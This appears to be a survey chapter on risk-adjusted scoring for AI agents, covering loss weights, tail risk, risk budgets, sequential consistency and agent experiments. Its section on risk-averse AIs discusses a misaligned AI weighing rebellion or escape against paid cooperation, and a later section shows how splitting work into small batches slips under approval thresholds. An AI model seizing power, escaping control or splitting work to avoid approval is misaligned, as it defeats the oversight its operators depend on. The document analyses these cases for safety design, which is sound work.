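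Past practice is another source for the weights. If staff routinely run the $8 check on folders like the one in our example but don't ask the owner, their λ lies between about 0.41 and 11.4, assuming no tail term. If they always ask, it is above 11.4. This inference assumes that the staff share the agent's probabilities. People who ask because they think one folder in 50 is valuable may be no more averse to losses than anyone else.

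### Break-even weights

A developer often doesn't need an exact weight, only to know which side of a threshold it is on. Setting the scores of two options equal gives the weight at which the choice between them changes. With λ and μ at 1, and the CVaR for the worst 1% as the tail measure, the scores for the folder are

- Delete: 75.55 − 2,045η
- Check first: 86.86 − 214.50η
- Ask the owner: 66.79 − 21.45η
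- Decline: 0

Asking ranks above checking when η exceeds 20.07/193.05, or about 0.104. Deleting ranks below declining when η exceeds 75.55/2,045, or about 0.037. The other thresholds are calculated the same way.

| Tail weight η | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 0.004 | Check, delete, ask, decline |
| 0.004 to 0.037 | Check, ask, delete, decline |
| 0.037 to 0.104 | Check, ask, decline, delete |
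| 0.104 to 0.405 | Ask, check, decline, delete |
| 0.405 to 3.11 | Ask, decline, check, delete |
| Above 3.11 | Decline, ask, check, delete |

An owner who is sure that η should be between 0.01 and 0.1 doesn't need to choose a more exact value, because the agent should check first at every value in that range.

With an η of 0.104, each dollar lost in the worst 1% of cases counts 1 + 0.104/0.01 = 11.4 times. Without a tail term, asking becomes better than checking when λ is also 11.4. The two values match because every failure that gets past either precaution falls in the worst 1%, so both terms penalise the same losses. For this choice, a larger λ could therefore replace the tail term.

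The thresholds also depend on the probabilities. If the chance of destroying valuable records were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, asking would overtake checking at an η of about 0.20. A twofold error in that probability therefore matters about as much as a twofold error in the weight.

### Weights in recent agent systems

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describe a program that monitors the messages between agents working as a team. When an agent leaves out something that the next one needs, the program can repair the message, for example by asking the sender. A repair takes computing and may disrupt work that would have succeeded. The researchers therefore damaged messages on purpose and ran each task to the end with and without a repair. They counted how often the repair turned a failure into a success, turned a success into a failure, or made no difference. A repair's score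 is

1.0 × helped − 0.25 × no difference − 2.0 × harmed − 0.25 × cost

The first three quantities are shares of past cases, and the cost is 1 for every repair. The program makes a repair only if its score is positive, there are at least five past cases, and the repair did harm in at most 5% of them. In the notation of S(a), λ is 2, because spoiling one task cancels out rescuing two, and there is no tail term.

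A repair that never does harm has a positive score if it helps in more than 40% of cases. Adding evidence that was already available passed this threshold with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, helping in 48% of 25 cases. Asking the sender failed with GPT-5.6-Terra because it helped in only 25% of 40 cases, but it would pass if both of the 0.25 weights were halved, which would lower the threshold to 22%. Su and colleagues don't explain why they chose their values or report testing others.

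The weight of 2.0 on harm had no effect on these decisions, because none of the repairs in the reported figures did harm. It could never have much effect, since a repair at the 5% ceiling on harm would need to help in 47% of cases instead of 40%. The ceiling is also weaker than it looks, because a repair that did no harm in 25 cases could still have a true harm rate as high as about 11%.

A gate like this does seem useful. On 90 tasks that required agents to share information, the DeepSeek team succeeded 63.3% of the time without repairs, 75.6% with the gate, and 56.7% when the program made repairs without consulting the gate. These results support selective repair but not any particular set of weights. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the gate held back every costly repair, yet success rose from 68.9% to 77.8%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate.

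Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, left the most debatable weight open. A harness is the software around a model that supplies plans, organises its use of tools and checks its work. The study tested several additions to a plain agent in simulated retail customer service. One addition was a prewritten plan for each task. Another was a verifier, which read the end of the conversation and could reject the result. A *false pass* was a wrong result that the system accepted as complete. The net value of an addition, compared with the plain agent, is

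V × (increase in success) + L × (reduction in false passes) − (increase in computing cost)

V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a false pass. The table gives the average net value per task for tasks that change an order or account, with V averaged over $1, $5 and $20.

| Addition | L = $2 | L = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten plan | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Verifier | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Plan, verifier and other controls | $0.55 | $99.20 |

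Net value rises linearly with L, so we can also use these figures to find where the ranking changes. The verifier overtakes the plan when a false pass costs more than about $3.40, and the full set of controls overtakes the verifier at about $70. The first threshold is much better supported than the second, because the verifier avoided false passes in 48.4% of cases and the plan in only about 17%. The full set avoided them in 49.8%, and its small lead over the verifier could easily be chance.

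The formula counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier rejects it, so it leaves out the loss from those rejections. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results but also 16 of 92 correct ones. If a rejected correct result is worth nothing, the verifier is worth using only if the penalty for a false pass is at least 16/83, or about a fifth, of the value of a success. The verifier also reads the conversation only after the agent has acted, so rejecting a mistaken refund doesn't bring the money back.

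Even so, leaving L open is easier to justify than fixing it at an arbitrary number. Zhang and colleagues measured how success, false passes and cost change together, and an operator who knows roughly what a false pass costs can use the results to choose. An operator can also tune a weight by running one agent at several settings, discarding any that is worse than another in every respect, and picking from the rest. The choice implies a weight. For instance, preferring the verifier to the plan implies that a false pass costs at least $3.40.

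### From a risk budget to a weight

An operator may find it easier to name a limit than a weight. A limit such as an average loss of at most $25 a day is called a risk budget. There is often a weight that leads to the same choices as the budget. Let J be the expected benefit of a way of running the agent, R its expected loss and δ the budget. The operator wants to maximize J while keeping R at or below δ.

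Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a price λ, zero or more, on each dollar of loss above the budget. The quantity to maximise becomes

J − λ(R − δ)

For any option within the budget, R − δ is zero or negative, so this quantity is at least as large as J. Its maximum over all options is therefore at least as large as the best J within the budget. If, for some λ, the maximum occurs at an option that loses exactly δ, the second part is zero and the quantity equals J. This option is within the budget, and no other option within the budget has a larger J, so it solves the original problem.

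λδ is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Maximising the whole quantity therefore means maximising J − λR, the risk-adjusted score with λ as the weight on expected loss. The weight found in this way is a *Lagrange multiplier*. If the option with the highest J is already within the budget, the multiplier is zero.

Suppose that an agent allowed to lose an average of R dollars a day can earn at most 20√R dollars a day. The score 20√R − λR is highest where its slope, 10/√R − λ, is zero, so a budget of $25 corresponds to λ = 10/√25 = 2. With that budget the agent earns $100 a day, and raising the budget to $26 would add $1.98. The multiplier λ is thus roughly the benefit of one more dollar of permitted loss.

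The operator can use this to test the budget. With a λ of 1, the agent would lose $100 a day and earn $200, for a net gain of $100 instead of $75. If the operator minds losing a dollar exactly as much as missing out on one, the budget is too low. The operator still chose a weight by setting a limit, since a budget of $25 implies a λ of 2.

Before training, nobody knows which λ will meet the budget. This is usual in safe reinforcement learning, whose formal problem is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. A common solution is to raise λ while the measured cost is above the budget and lower it while it is below.

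Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used this method to train models that answer questions about images. They wanted to reduce the errors that people are likely to miss. If only 40% of people had judged an item correctly, a wrong answer from the model had a loss of 0.6, and if 80% had, it had a loss of 0.2. The training program estimated the average loss in each round, smoothed it over recent rounds and updated the weight:

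new λ = old λ + step size × (smoothed loss − budget)

The program also kept λ between zero and a fixed maximum. With a budget of 0.10, a smoothed loss of 0.16 and a step size of 0.5, λ would rise from 1 to 1.03. If the smoothed loss later dropped to 0.08, λ would fall by 0.01 per round.

The table shows the results for one of three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Weight on errors people miss | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where errors are hard to spot | Average loss |
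|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 58.9% | 0.124 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 78.8% | 60.7% | 0.121 |
| Fixed at 1 | 77.5% | 59.6% | 0.124 |
| Adjusted during training | 78.3% | 64.7% | 0.112 |

The adjusted weight produced the lowest loss on all three models, although a fixed weight gave higher overall accuracy on two of them. Of the budgets tested, which included zero, 0.1 worked best. With a budget of zero, the loss can't go below the budget, so λ can never fall and tends to climb to its maximum.

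The adjustment didn't guarantee a low loss either. The final models' average loss on new questions was between 0.112 and 0.147, above the budget that had worked best. Pang and colleagues compared budgets by the models' results on a validation set, which is a set of questions held back for such comparisons. They didn't ask people how much they mind an error they can't spot. Their models answered questions instead of taking actions, so the study shows that the update rule can work but not that it makes agents safe.

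### Penalties and hard limits

The derivation assumed that some weight leads to an option that uses up exactly the budget. With only a few options, there may be no such weight. Suppose a cautious plan has a benefit of 0 and a risk of 0, a moderate plan has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 5, and a bold plan has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 10. With a weight of λ on risk, their scores are 0, 4 − 5λ and 10 − 10λ. The moderate plan beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.8, and beats the bold one only if λ is above 1.2. No weight meets both conditions, but a ceiling of 6 on risk selects the moderate plan, because it rules out the bold plan and the moderate plan has more benefit than the cautious one.

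If an operator raised λ past 1, the agent would switch from the bold plan to the cautious one, and no value of λ would make it choose the moderate plan. A penalty on the square of the risk could, because with a weight of 0.1 the moderate plan scores 1.5 and the other two score 0.

If the agent randomises, picking the bold plan with probability 0.6 and the cautious plan otherwise, its average benefit and average risk are both 6. This mixture meets the ceiling on average and brings more benefit than the moderate plan. Randomising also restores the link between limits and weights, because at a λ of 1 the bold and cautious plans tie, and so does every mixture of them, including the one with an average risk of exactly 6.

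The purpose of the ceiling determines whether the mixture is acceptable. If risk means the chance of one particular loss to one firm, the firm has no obvious reason to care whether that chance comes from the plan or from the random draw. But if each run affects a different customer, six customers in ten face a risk of 10. To protect each customer, the ceiling must apply to every plan the agent carries out, which rules out the mixture. A limit on tail loss can also make randomising less attractive. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the folder, the CVaR for the worst 0.01% is $20,000, the same as for deleting it every time.

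Risk ceilings also have two problems. A ceiling of 6 rules out a plan with a risk of 6.1 however much good it would do, while a risk of 5.9 counts no more against a plan than no risk at all. Adding a penalty for risks below the ceiling, as BRIDGE does, fixes the second problem but not the first.

An absolute prohibition goes further than a penalty and removes an action from the list before the agent scores anything. For example, an operator might forbid the agent to delete any folder under a legal hold. One argument for prohibitions is that the agent may badly overestimate an action's benefit, either through an honest error or because an attacker has misled it. If it wrongly believes that a deletion will save the company millions, that supposed benefit can outweigh a penalty, but it can't override a prohibition that doesn't depend on the estimate. Prohibitions are also easier to audit, because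 an inspector can search the agent's records for forbidden actions without judging every probability it used.

It is hard to specify what the agent must never do. Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a death, so a rule against ever risking one would forbid nearly everything, possibly including inaction. An infinite λ has the same effect. The rule therefore has to name specific actions or set a minimum probability at which it applies, and choosing that probability takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a weight. A rule that names actions will sometimes be wrong. For example, an agent forbidden to shut down a server without approval can't stop an attack at night if nobody answers. Prohibitions are therefore best for irreversible actions that are almost never right and whose risks the agent estimates badly.

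### The user, the developer and everyone else

If a software company runs the folder agent for a client, and the folder holds records about the client's customers, then the company, the client and the customers could each want a different λ. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of thinking about the company and the client. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should take the risks she would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to good results, and its developer sets or restricts its attitude to risk.

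The choice between them depends partly on why people are cautious. When an adviser gambles a cautious saver's retirement money and wins, the saver has lost nothing if she was cautious only to protect her money. If she also values not having her savings gambled with, she has lost something even though she is richer. The proxy model fits this second view, and is more natural for an assistant that writes e-mails in the user's name than for one that picks investments.

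There are many arrangements between these two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven, shown here in order of increasing control by the developer.

| Arrangement | How the agent gets its attitude to risk |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | It copies the user |
| Deference with guardrails | It copies the user, within limits |
| Adjustable default | It starts from a default and moves part of the way toward the user |
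| Group calibration | It follows what is common among people like the user |
| Menu | The user picks from several fixed attitudes |
| Fixed by domain | The developer sets one attitude for each kind of task or level of stakes |
| Fixed | The developer sets one attitude for everything |

A menu spares users from having to name a weight. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare choosing from one to choosing between investment funds. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. A developer could similarly publish how often each version of a travel assistant misses flights and how long its users wait in airports.

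A developer who doesn't know users' attitudes to risk still needs a default. Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seat belts, but doesn't need it to arrive late because she was repairing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that Buchak counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of denying them a chance of gain. Treating the first harm as more important is already a risk-averse judgement.

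In the folder example, the better default depends on the range of λ among users. If the agent asks an owner whose λ is 1, she is $20.07 worse off by her own standard than if it had only checked. If it only checks for an owner whose λ is 12, she is $1.17 worse off than if it had asked. When both kinds of owner are equally common, checking is the better default, even though it is less cautious. Asking would be better if the second owner's λ were above about 22. A developer who adopts the "most cautious reasonable attitude" therefore still has to decide whether a λ of 22 is reasonable.

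Neither the user nor the developer can accept a risk on behalf of other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is very averse to being late and whose self-driving car speeds to get her there on time. Raising the weight on her losses makes everyone else on the road less safe. A score can avoid this by using separate terms for losses to the user and losses to others. The user could then choose the weight on her own losses, while the developer or the law sets a minimum weight, or a ceiling, for losses to others.

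A user's approval is good evidence of her attitude to risk only if she had time to consider the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may try to avoid liability by asking for approval at the last second. They discuss the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and prosecutors charged only the driver.

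### AIs that are cautious about their own resources

The proposals so far concern an agent's caution with other people's interests. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources under their own control, such as money and computing power. This is meant to protect against an AI that turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. If such an AI were risk-averse, it might cooperate for a small but likely payment rather than try to seize power with a lower chance of success.

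The proposal uses exponential utility, in the form u(w) = 1 − exp(−α·w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the value of future payments. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose α is 0.01, and the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it enormous wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose it also thinks that there is only a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

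0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01·x)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day spread over time. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would want more than half of everything it could seize.

The exact α matters less than one might expect. An α of 0.000001 makes the AI nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and an offer of $3.94 million still secures its cooperation. But if α is too high, the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn a larger sum with a 51% chance.

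An AI of this kind need not be cautious with its users' money. Forethought compares it to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with her own savings but whose bonus rewards her for taking risks with the fund's money. The AI's attitude to its own wealth and the weights in S(a) are therefore separate design choices.

The proposal works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it offers little protection against an AI that is almost certain to win. Forethought therefore proposes making deals with earlier, weaker AIs and using their work to make later ones safe. Rivals might also try to outbid the developer, but the AI would have good reason to trust them less, since any offer could be a test.

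Threats are harder to deal with than bribes. Suppose the AI has $1,000. Its utility is then 0.99995, so no further payment can add more than 0.00005, while losing everything would take away almost all of its utility. If an adversary threatens to destroy its holdings unless it helps him, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that he would carry out the threat matters about 20 times as much to the AI as any further payment could.

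Defenders of the proposal reply that the developer can also take away what the AI has, and can observe its behaviour more closely than an outsider can. If helping the adversary carries a 30% chance that the developer finds out and confiscates everything, and refusing carries a 5% chance that the adversary carries out his threat, the AI should refuse. But then the AI cooperates more from fear of losing what it has than because of the wage. An AI that came to see its developer as the greater danger to its savings would have a reason to escape. The defence also requires the developer to watch the AI closely, which is likely to become harder as AIs become more capable.

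## What changes when actions come in sequence?

Small risks accumulate over a task, and a rule that judges single steps sensibly can judge the whole task badly. Tail losses, unlike expected losses, can't simply be added across steps, so an agent that penalises them may abandon its plan halfway through. There are several remedies, but each either makes the agent behave strangely in some situations or takes much more computing. None of them helps with harm from a combination of steps unless the agent keeps a record of what it has already done.

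### How small risks accumulate

If an agent takes twenty independent steps, each with a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For that chance to be only 1%, each step's chance of failure would have to be about 0.05%.

If each of twenty steps has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails depends on how the failures are related. It is 1% if a shared flaw makes all the steps fail together, and 20% if no two steps ever fail together.

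Suppose each failure costs $100. The expected loss for the task is then $20 in all three cases. In any run, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, so the average total is the sum of the averages, however the failures are related. (If the agent stops at its first failure, it may never reach the later steps. Their expected losses are then smaller, and the total for independent steps is $18.21.)

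CVaR doesn't add up in this way. Each step has a CVaR of $100 for the worst 1% of cases, so the sum over twenty steps is $2,000. That is the correct CVaR for the task if all the steps fail together. If they fail independently, it is about $210, and if the failures never coincide, it is $100. A score that subtracts a tail penalty at every step would therefore subtract almost ten times too much when the steps fail independently.

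### A plan the agent abandons

Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent enters a bad state, where it loses 10, or a good one. In the good state, it must choose between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble that loses 0 or 6 with equal chance. The agent judges its options by the mean loss plus the average loss in the worst half of cases. In the notation of S(a), λ and η are both 1, T is the CVaR for the worst 50%, and there is no benefit.

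| | Sure loss of 4 | Gamble on 0 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: mean loss | 7 | 6.5 |
| Before the toss: average of the worst half | 10 | 10 |
| **Before the toss: sum** | **17** | **16.5** |
| In the good state: mean loss | 4 | 3 |
| In the good state: average of the worst half | 4 | 6 |
| **In the good state: sum** | **8** | **9** |

Before the toss, the agent plans to gamble. Once it reaches the good state, it prefers the sure loss, even though its options haven't changed and it knew it might end up there. Before the toss, the bad state made up the whole worst half of cases, so a loss of 6 in the good state didn't count toward the tail. After the toss, the agent recalculates the worst half using only the cases that remain, and this half includes the loss of 6.

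This is *time inconsistency*. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) gives the usual requirement that an option judged less risky in every state at the next stage should also be judged less risky now. The sure loss is equally good in the bad state and better in the good state, yet worse before the toss. An agent that foresaw its change of mind would give up as much as 0.25 before the toss to remove the sure loss from its later options. Ranking options by their mean alone never causes this problem, because the average of the later averages is the overall average.

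### Sticking to the first plan

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways of using CVaR over a sequence. *Fixed* CVaR uses the same worst fraction of future outcomes at every stage, as in the coin example, and is inconsistent. *Precommitted* CVaR evaluates everything from the starting point. *Nested* CVaR works backward from the end, applying CVaR at each stage to the risk values of the next stage.

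In one example, outcomes are measured as gains. An agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a second choice, where it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 otherwise. At the start, the agent judges each plan by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. This average is 0.7 if it plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to take the certain option, so it plans to gamble. If it reaches the second choice and applies the same measure to the outcomes still possible, the gamble is worth −2, so it takes the certain 0 instead.

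A precommitted agent adjusts the fraction of worst outcomes it averages over. The outcomes of the second choice make up the entire worst 10% as seen from the start, so when the agent reaches that choice, it averages over all of them and takes the gamble.

The drawback is that bad luck makes the precommitted agent bolder. Gagne and Dayan simulated a walker on a grid that gained 3 by leaving on the right, lost 2 by quitting on the left, and lost 15 by falling off the bottom. Moves to the right slipped downward twice as often. With the tail set at the worst 18%, the precommitted walker kept heading right even from the bottom row, although a walker that started there with the same setting would have quit. The fixed walker set off for the goal but turned back if it slipped, and the nested walker quit immediately.

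Good luck has the opposite effect. In a second paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) simulated a walker going around a lava pit. The precommitted walker passed close to the pit early on and, if it survived, kept further away afterward.

Both patterns follow from the starting point, but an operator may not want either. An agent whose database migration has already gone wrong is in the tail of its original plan's outcomes. Under precommitment, it would ignore how bad things could get and minimise the average loss, when most people would want it to stop and ask.

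### Applying the measure at every step

Nested CVaR avoids changes of plan because the agent builds its present evaluation from its later ones. If the agent halves the mean plus tail in the coin example, a sure loss of 4 counts as 4, and the gamble counts as 4.5 in the good state. Carrying these values back to the start gives 8.5 for the sure loss and 8.625 for the gamble, so the agent prefers the sure loss at both times, even though that plan is worse by its original standard.

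The distortion can be far larger. Gagne and Dayan extended their example to include a loss of 5 that the agent could reach only through four unlikely events in a row, each with a probability of 10%. At every stage, the next unlikely event makes up the worst 10% of outcomes, so nested CVaR treats the loss of 5 as if it were certain. The agent then takes a sure loss of 4 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 5.

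In another of their problems, each stage gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 otherwise. Over ten stages, the worst 10% of totals average a gain of about 4.3. Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at the same 10% level at each stage, gives −10. That is the total from losing at every stage, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

Nesting sometimes makes CVaR too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 only if it survives two steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the run. It misses the reward 9.75% of the time, so the worst 10% of runs average only 0.025. Nested CVaR treats each 5% chance of failure as 50%, because failures make up half of the worst 10% of outcomes at each step, and so it values the task at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a single step had the same 9.75% chance of ending the run, nested CVaR would value the task at 0.025, so splitting the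 risk between two steps makes the value ten times higher.

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, object to nested measures because their value depends on how the risk unfolds across steps as well as on the distribution of the total, which makes it difficult to interpret. For a language-model agent, the number of steps can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether it deletes files with one command or several.

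### Carrying the remaining allowance

An agent can also carry out its first plan by keeping track of its losses so far. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns CVaR into an ordinary average once the threshold t is fixed, because the agent is then penalized only for the amount by which its total loss exceeds t. Whether the next loss pushes the total past t depends on how much the agent has already lost, so the state must include t minus the losses so far.

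In the coin example, any t from 6 to 10 gives the correct result. With t = 8, neither a loss of 4 nor a loss of 6 in the good state uses up the allowance, so only the mean matters and the agent gambles as planned. If the agent had already lost 4 in an earlier step, the best action in the same state would change. The gamble could then exceed the allowance by 2, and each unit of excess counts twice (1 divided by the worst fraction, ½). The gamble would therefore count as a loss of 3 + ½ × 2 × 2 = 5, which is worse than the sure loss of 4.

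Like precommitment, this method makes the agent bold once its losses have used up the allowance. Each further dollar of loss then counts the same, so the agent minimises its average loss.

The extra variable also makes planning much harder. An agent with 1,000 possible situations that tracks its losses to the nearest dollar, up to $20,000, has about 20 million states to plan for. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as intractable except for very simple problems. A version of this approach also failed to control the tail in Tetteh and Fleming's PointGoal1 task.

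Some published methods track the worst fraction instead of the remaining allowance, adjusting it after each step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives one-step counterexamples to several of these methods. Gagne and Dayan used a method of this kind to compute their precommitted policies, so those policies may not be exactly optimal. The worked example above doesn't depend on that method.

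### Entropic risk and its conditions

*Entropic risk* avoids the conflict between planning ahead and choosing later. It is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, written for losses:

R(L) = (1/A) · ln E[exp(A·L)]

The exponential of a sum is a product, exp(A·L₁) · exp(A·L₂), so the agent can average over the second step, given the result of the first, and then average over the first. In the coin example, the bad state contributes ½·exp(10A) to both options before the toss, so it cancels. The agent therefore compares exp(4A) with (1 + exp(6A))/2 both before and after the toss. It gambles if A is below about 0.24 and takes the sure loss if A is higher.

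Entropic risk has both of the properties needed here. It depends only on the distribution of the total, and the agent can calculate it one stage at a time. Hau and colleagues cite a proof that the only other measures with both properties are the plain average and the worst case, which are entropic risk's two limits.

Discounting, which makes later losses count less, complicates this. If a loss shrinks by a factor c, its entropic risk doesn't shrink by c unless A changes as well:

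R with coefficient A of (c·L) = c × R with coefficient c·A of L

With a discount factor γ per step, an agent that started with A must therefore use A·γᵗ after t steps. Suppose A is 0.3, γ is 0.9, and the agent faces the choice in the good state three steps after the start. At that point it should use 0.3 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.22, so its original plan is to gamble. An agent that resets A to 0.3 on arrival takes the sure loss instead, so it is again inconsistent with its plan. Entropic risk is consistent with a constant A when there is no discounting, but with discounting A must shrink at each step.

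The best policy can therefore change with time even if the situation doesn't. If this agent faced the same choice after one or two steps, it would take the sure loss, but from the third step onward it would always gamble. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy always stops changing after finitely many steps. If A is close enough to zero, some optimal policy never changes.

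A developer who wants a policy that doesn't change over time at any A can apply entropic risk recursively at each step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this guarantees an optimal policy of that kind. But the agent then minimises a nested risk measure instead of the entropic risk of its total discounted loss.

Entropic risk is also hard to use in practice, because few people could say what A they want. Marthe and colleagues compute the best policy for every A. The best policy changes at only finitely many values of A, so the result is a finite list. Instead of choosing A, a developer can pick the policy on the list with the best CVaR or the lowest chance of exceeding a stated loss. The policy with the best CVaR on the list may still not have the best CVaR overall, because the list leaves out policies that depend on past losses. The approximation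 is also weaker when the tail is heavy, the case that matters most for rare, severe losses.

### Chains of agents

Many systems divide a job among several agents, each of which works on the previous one's output. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, represent the possible divisions as a graph in which each link is an agent and each path from start to finish is a way of doing the job. They look for the path with the lowest VaR, where the loss of a path is the largest loss of any agent on it. For a drone that flies through several rooms, for example, the loss depends on the closest it comes to an obstacle in any room.

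The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so testing every path would take too long. The algorithm instead divides a risk budget along the path. If the whole job may exceed some loss in 10% of cases, the algorithm might allow one agent 2% and another 1%. The chance that at least one agent exceeds the loss is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the job stays within 10% regardless of how the failures are related.

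On one task with eight agents, the algorithm gave them between 0% and 2.3% each. Across all the test tasks, it found the same path as an exhaustive search, and its VaR estimates were within a few percentage points of the intended level.

The method is too restrictive when failures coincide, just as a 20% allowance for twenty steps is excessive if they all fail together. In an artificial test, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 between losses but broke down when losses were completely correlated. Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is plausible for losses that concern behaviour rather than accuracy. That seems optimistic for language-model agents, which may share a model and pass each other misleading text. The experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning on game-like control tasks, with up to 10,000 samples. That is enough for a 10% tail, but a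 budget of 0.1% divided among eight agents would leave each with about one sample in its tail.

### Harm from a combination of steps

Scoring a sequence of actions by its largest single loss, or by the sum of its losses, misses harm that the steps cause only in combination. Suppose the folder of valuable records has a backup. Deleting the folder costs $40, the price of restoring it. Deleting the backup costs nothing while the folder exists. If a program scores each deletion separately, the largest loss and the total are both $40, but an agent that deletes both the folder and the backup destroys records worth $20,000.

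If an agent about to delete a backup knows that the original folder is already gone, it can assign the full loss to that deletion and decide against it. The score then needs no new term, but the state must include the relevant history. If one agent tidies folders and another removes old backups, each may be unaware of what the other has deleted. To prevent the harm at the first deletion, an agent would also have to consider what is likely to happen to the backup later.

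Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, study objectives that depend on the whole record of what an agent has done. In their example, a robot has to explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but trying to enter one of them may damage the robot beyond repair. The value of another visit to a room depends on how often the robot has been there, so no fixed reward per visit describes the aim. They add a running record of visits to the state and apply entropic risk to the final result.

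In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent could get stuck on difficult ground, raising A from 0.001 to 1,000 made the agent more cautious, as intended. The worst cost in 128 runs fell from 0.93 to 0.48, but the average cost nearly doubled, from 0.167 to 0.30.

The same framework could assign a large loss to deleting both the folder and its backup. Santos and colleagues tested exploration, imitation and trade-offs between goals, but not combinations of this kind. Someone would still have to specify which combinations are harmful. The number of possible records also grows so fast that the agent can't plan for all of them in advance, so it has to search ahead from its current position.

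### How small steps slip under a threshold

Suppose an agent must ask for approval before any step with an expected loss above $10. A clean-up job with an expected loss of $100 needs approval. If the agent divides it into twenty batches with an expected loss of $5 each, it never has to ask, although the job is as dangerous as before.

Scoring each step separately can also undervalue checks. An $8 check that catches 90% of failures saves only $4.50 on one batch, so an agent scoring step by step would reject it for each of the twenty batches. If a single $8 check could cover the whole job, it would save $90.

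Agents usually work in small steps, so an agent that does so need not be trying to evade anything. But if training penalises requests for approval, it will favour policies that divide the work more finely. Banks have long had a similar problem with customers who split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

Splitting an action into batches doesn't reduce the total expected-loss penalty, because twenty penalties on $5 add up to one penalty on $100. It does avoid the approval threshold, which treats every amount below it as zero. An operator can therefore keep a running total and require approval when the *sum* of expected losses passes $10, which here happens at the third batch. The total needs to cover every agent working on the job, and it shouldn't reset whenever an agent starts what it says is a new task. A running total also makes the agent more likely to run out of budget before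 it finishes. Studies of two agent systems, CASEL and TAS, reached opposite findings on whether a task-wide budget helps.

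## Do agents that use such scores choose better?

Agents that use a risk-adjusted score sometimes choose better, but few experiments show that the score itself is the reason. In one simulation, weighing severity as well as the chance of error halved the rate of serious harm. In another study, limiting tail risk made agents much harder to attack, but the comparison was with agents that had no limit. In the experiment that comes closest to computing S(a) for each action, the agent made more progress on its tasks but also more critical errors.

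### Trying every option from the same point

A log of an agent's work shows what followed the action it chose, but not what would have followed a different one. Liu and colleagues collected this missing data for SURE-Act, their controller that chooses among four types of action. They used ToolSandbox, the simulated environment that AMV-Guard's developers also used. At 1,036 decision points, they paused an agent and copied the environment once for each permitted type of action. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that type of action for one turn, then let it finish the task in its own way. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each recording whether the task succeeded, the interaction cost, and whether the agent made a critical error.

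A small language model learned to predict these three numbers from the recent conversation. SURE-Act subtracts the predicted cost and error from the predicted success, with both weights at 1. The controller uses the predictions only to rank actions; they aren't calibrated probabilities.

Halving or doubling either weight barely changed the results. This is weak evidence of robustness, because critical errors followed between 3.4% and 4.8% of actions of every type. Searching was no safer on this measure than making an irreversible change, since the agent could still make a critical error later. The risk term therefore did little to help the controller choose between actions.

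Good predictions don't guarantee a good ranking when the differences between actions are small. Liu and colleagues therefore added a *ranking loss* to the training. For two actions whose observed scores differ by g, it equals

max(0, g − predicted difference)

If one action scores 0.3 more than another and the controller predicts a difference of only 0.1, the ranking loss is 0.2. Adding this loss raised the average score of the chosen actions by 0.0309, on a scale where a finished task is worth 1. It helped in 250 of the 330 splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

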